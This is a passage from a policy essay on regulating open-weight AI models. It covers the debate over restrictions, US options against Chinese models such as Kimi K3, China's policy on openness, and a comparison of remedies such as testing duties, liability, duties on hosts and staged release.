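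Opponents argue that restrictions would protect closed developers from competition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that licensing, export controls and liability for misuse are easier to comply with if a company can see who is using its model and cut them off. An open developer might be liable for what a stranger did to its weights, with no way to prevent it. Exemptions for small models don't solve this, because an open developer loses them as it approaches the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied for licensing and export controls.

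Part of this argument is outdated because it relies on the claim that even the best models gave attackers only negligible help. Eight months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The point about unequal burdens still holds. The proposed remedy is also close to MacCarthy's: outside testing before release, results shared with government institutes, and a written explanation of the decision to publish. The two proposals differ mainly on what should happen to a model that does badly in testing.

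Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, makes a more practical objection. A closed developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and an attacker can switch to someone else's model. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. His objection is strong for abilities that open models already have, but it doesn't apply to abilities that only the leading closed models have. In hacking, that lead has recently been four to seven months. Revoking access protects people during that time, while software companies can fix flaws in their products.

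### Chinese models and the Kimi K3 contracts

The administration has considered several ways to restrict Chinese open models. According to Axios, these include restrictions under supply-chain rules, an order that would let US companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and placing developers on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a listed firm without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that no developer had been put on that list over distillation by mid-October. The newsletter describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

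The law may not apply when someone simply downloads a model. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in trade controls, has argued that courts might treat published weights as information, which is exempt from some of these powers, rather than as a service or a transaction. The Biden administration's earlier export controls, from January 2025, avoided this problem because they covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published ones, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

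Kimi K3 is different because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from hostile countries that it considers a security risk, and such an agreement is plainly a transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host that kept paying it would break the law.

Blocking the contracts would remove K3 from the big American clouds, where most large customers would otherwise buy it. It would not delete any copies or stop a company from running K3 internally under the public licence. It could also backfire, because a developer that expected such a ban could return to a licence like DeepSeek's, which requires no contract. The developer would give up its share of the hosts' revenue, but the government would no longer have a transaction to regulate.

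Chip controls may delay future Chinese models, but they have no effect on weights that are already public. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The restrictions may even encourage open releases, which already help Chinese developers cope with their shortage of chips.

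### China's support for openness and control

China's government could stop the country's companies from releasing open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that it hasn't done so because officials didn't consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, then for keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight.

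Open releases bring Chinese companies customers, investors and staff. They also put the country's technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that the Chinese government will end these releases once dissidents can use the models, although many outsiders expect it to. The best models need costly hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large audience in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance.

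Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China may decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger.

Chinese developers therefore know that the government could stop them from releasing models openly, but not how dangerous a model would have to be before it did. That could make a company more careful, because a serious incident might end open releases for everyone, but it could also make a company hurry to release a model before the rules change. A published threshold would remove that reason to hurry.

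China already regulates companies that offer AI services to its public, with particular attention to political content. Those rules apply to Chinese companies that host a model, but not to an American company that runs the same weights.

### Which remedy interrupts which step

The main remedies interrupt different steps in the chain from open releases to lower safety standards, and most come too late for weights that are already public:

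| Remedy | Step it interrupts | Effect on weights already released |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing duties | Safety as a competitive cost; falling standards | None on existing copies |
| Liability | Safety as a competitive cost | Some, through companies that still run the model |
| Duties on hosts | Safety as a competitive cost | Strong on hosted copies, none on private ones |
| Staged release | Rivals' rush to respond | None |
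| Public funding | Dependence on service revenue; safety as a competitive cost | Some, through filters and repairs to vulnerable software |

Requiring all developers to do the same testing is the most direct way to counter a race to the bottom, because testing doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage when its competitors must do it too. The requirement works only if it covers both open and closed developers, including foreign ones. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of access to the American market and seeking an agreement with China. A fixed standard would also stop each release from loosening the rules for the next. Requiring openness is a separate policy with its own risks, such as the higher prices of the openness trap.

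Liability makes a developer pay for harm even to people who aren't its customers, but only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 million and halves the chance would save the public $5 million on average. If the developer has only $300 million to lose, the safeguard would save it just $150,000 on average, so the developer won't buy it. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Suing would be harder if the developer were foreign and someone else had altered the weights.

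Legal duties on hosts are the best option for models that are already public. Suppose running a model costs a host $2 per million tokens with filters and $1.90 without them. Passing on the saving would let the host charge 5% less and, by Demirer and colleagues' estimate, sell about 5.5% more. A law that requires every host to use filters removes this incentive to drop them. The benefit could be large, since safeguards on the service made DeepSeek's V4 Pro much more resistant to attack.

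But hosts are downstream companies, and a weak duty on them alone could backfire, as it does in the game by Laufer and colleagues. If every host must filter dangerous requests, a developer may spend less on built-in safeguards, which are the only protection when people run the model at home. A law that puts a duty on hosts should therefore put one on developers too.

Staged release is the least burdensome option for developers. Moonshot and MiniMax have both, for their own reasons, sold access to a model for a short time before publishing its weights. During that time a developer can watch how people misuse the model and still fix it or cancel the release. It can also give the model early to people who defend important software. A common minimum of, say, 60 days would let developers wait without losing market share to one another and give them more time as the only seller. But the delay achieves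 little unless someone has the power to stop a release when something goes wrong.

Public money could pay for safety work that customers won't buy. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, and the signatories of the July letter want the government to fund shared testing tools. A government could also pay for free filters that small hosts can install. It could fund work to fix software flaws before open models can be used to exploit them, which would protect people whichever model an attacker uses. But funding the training of more open models without testing requirements could add another competitor to the race.
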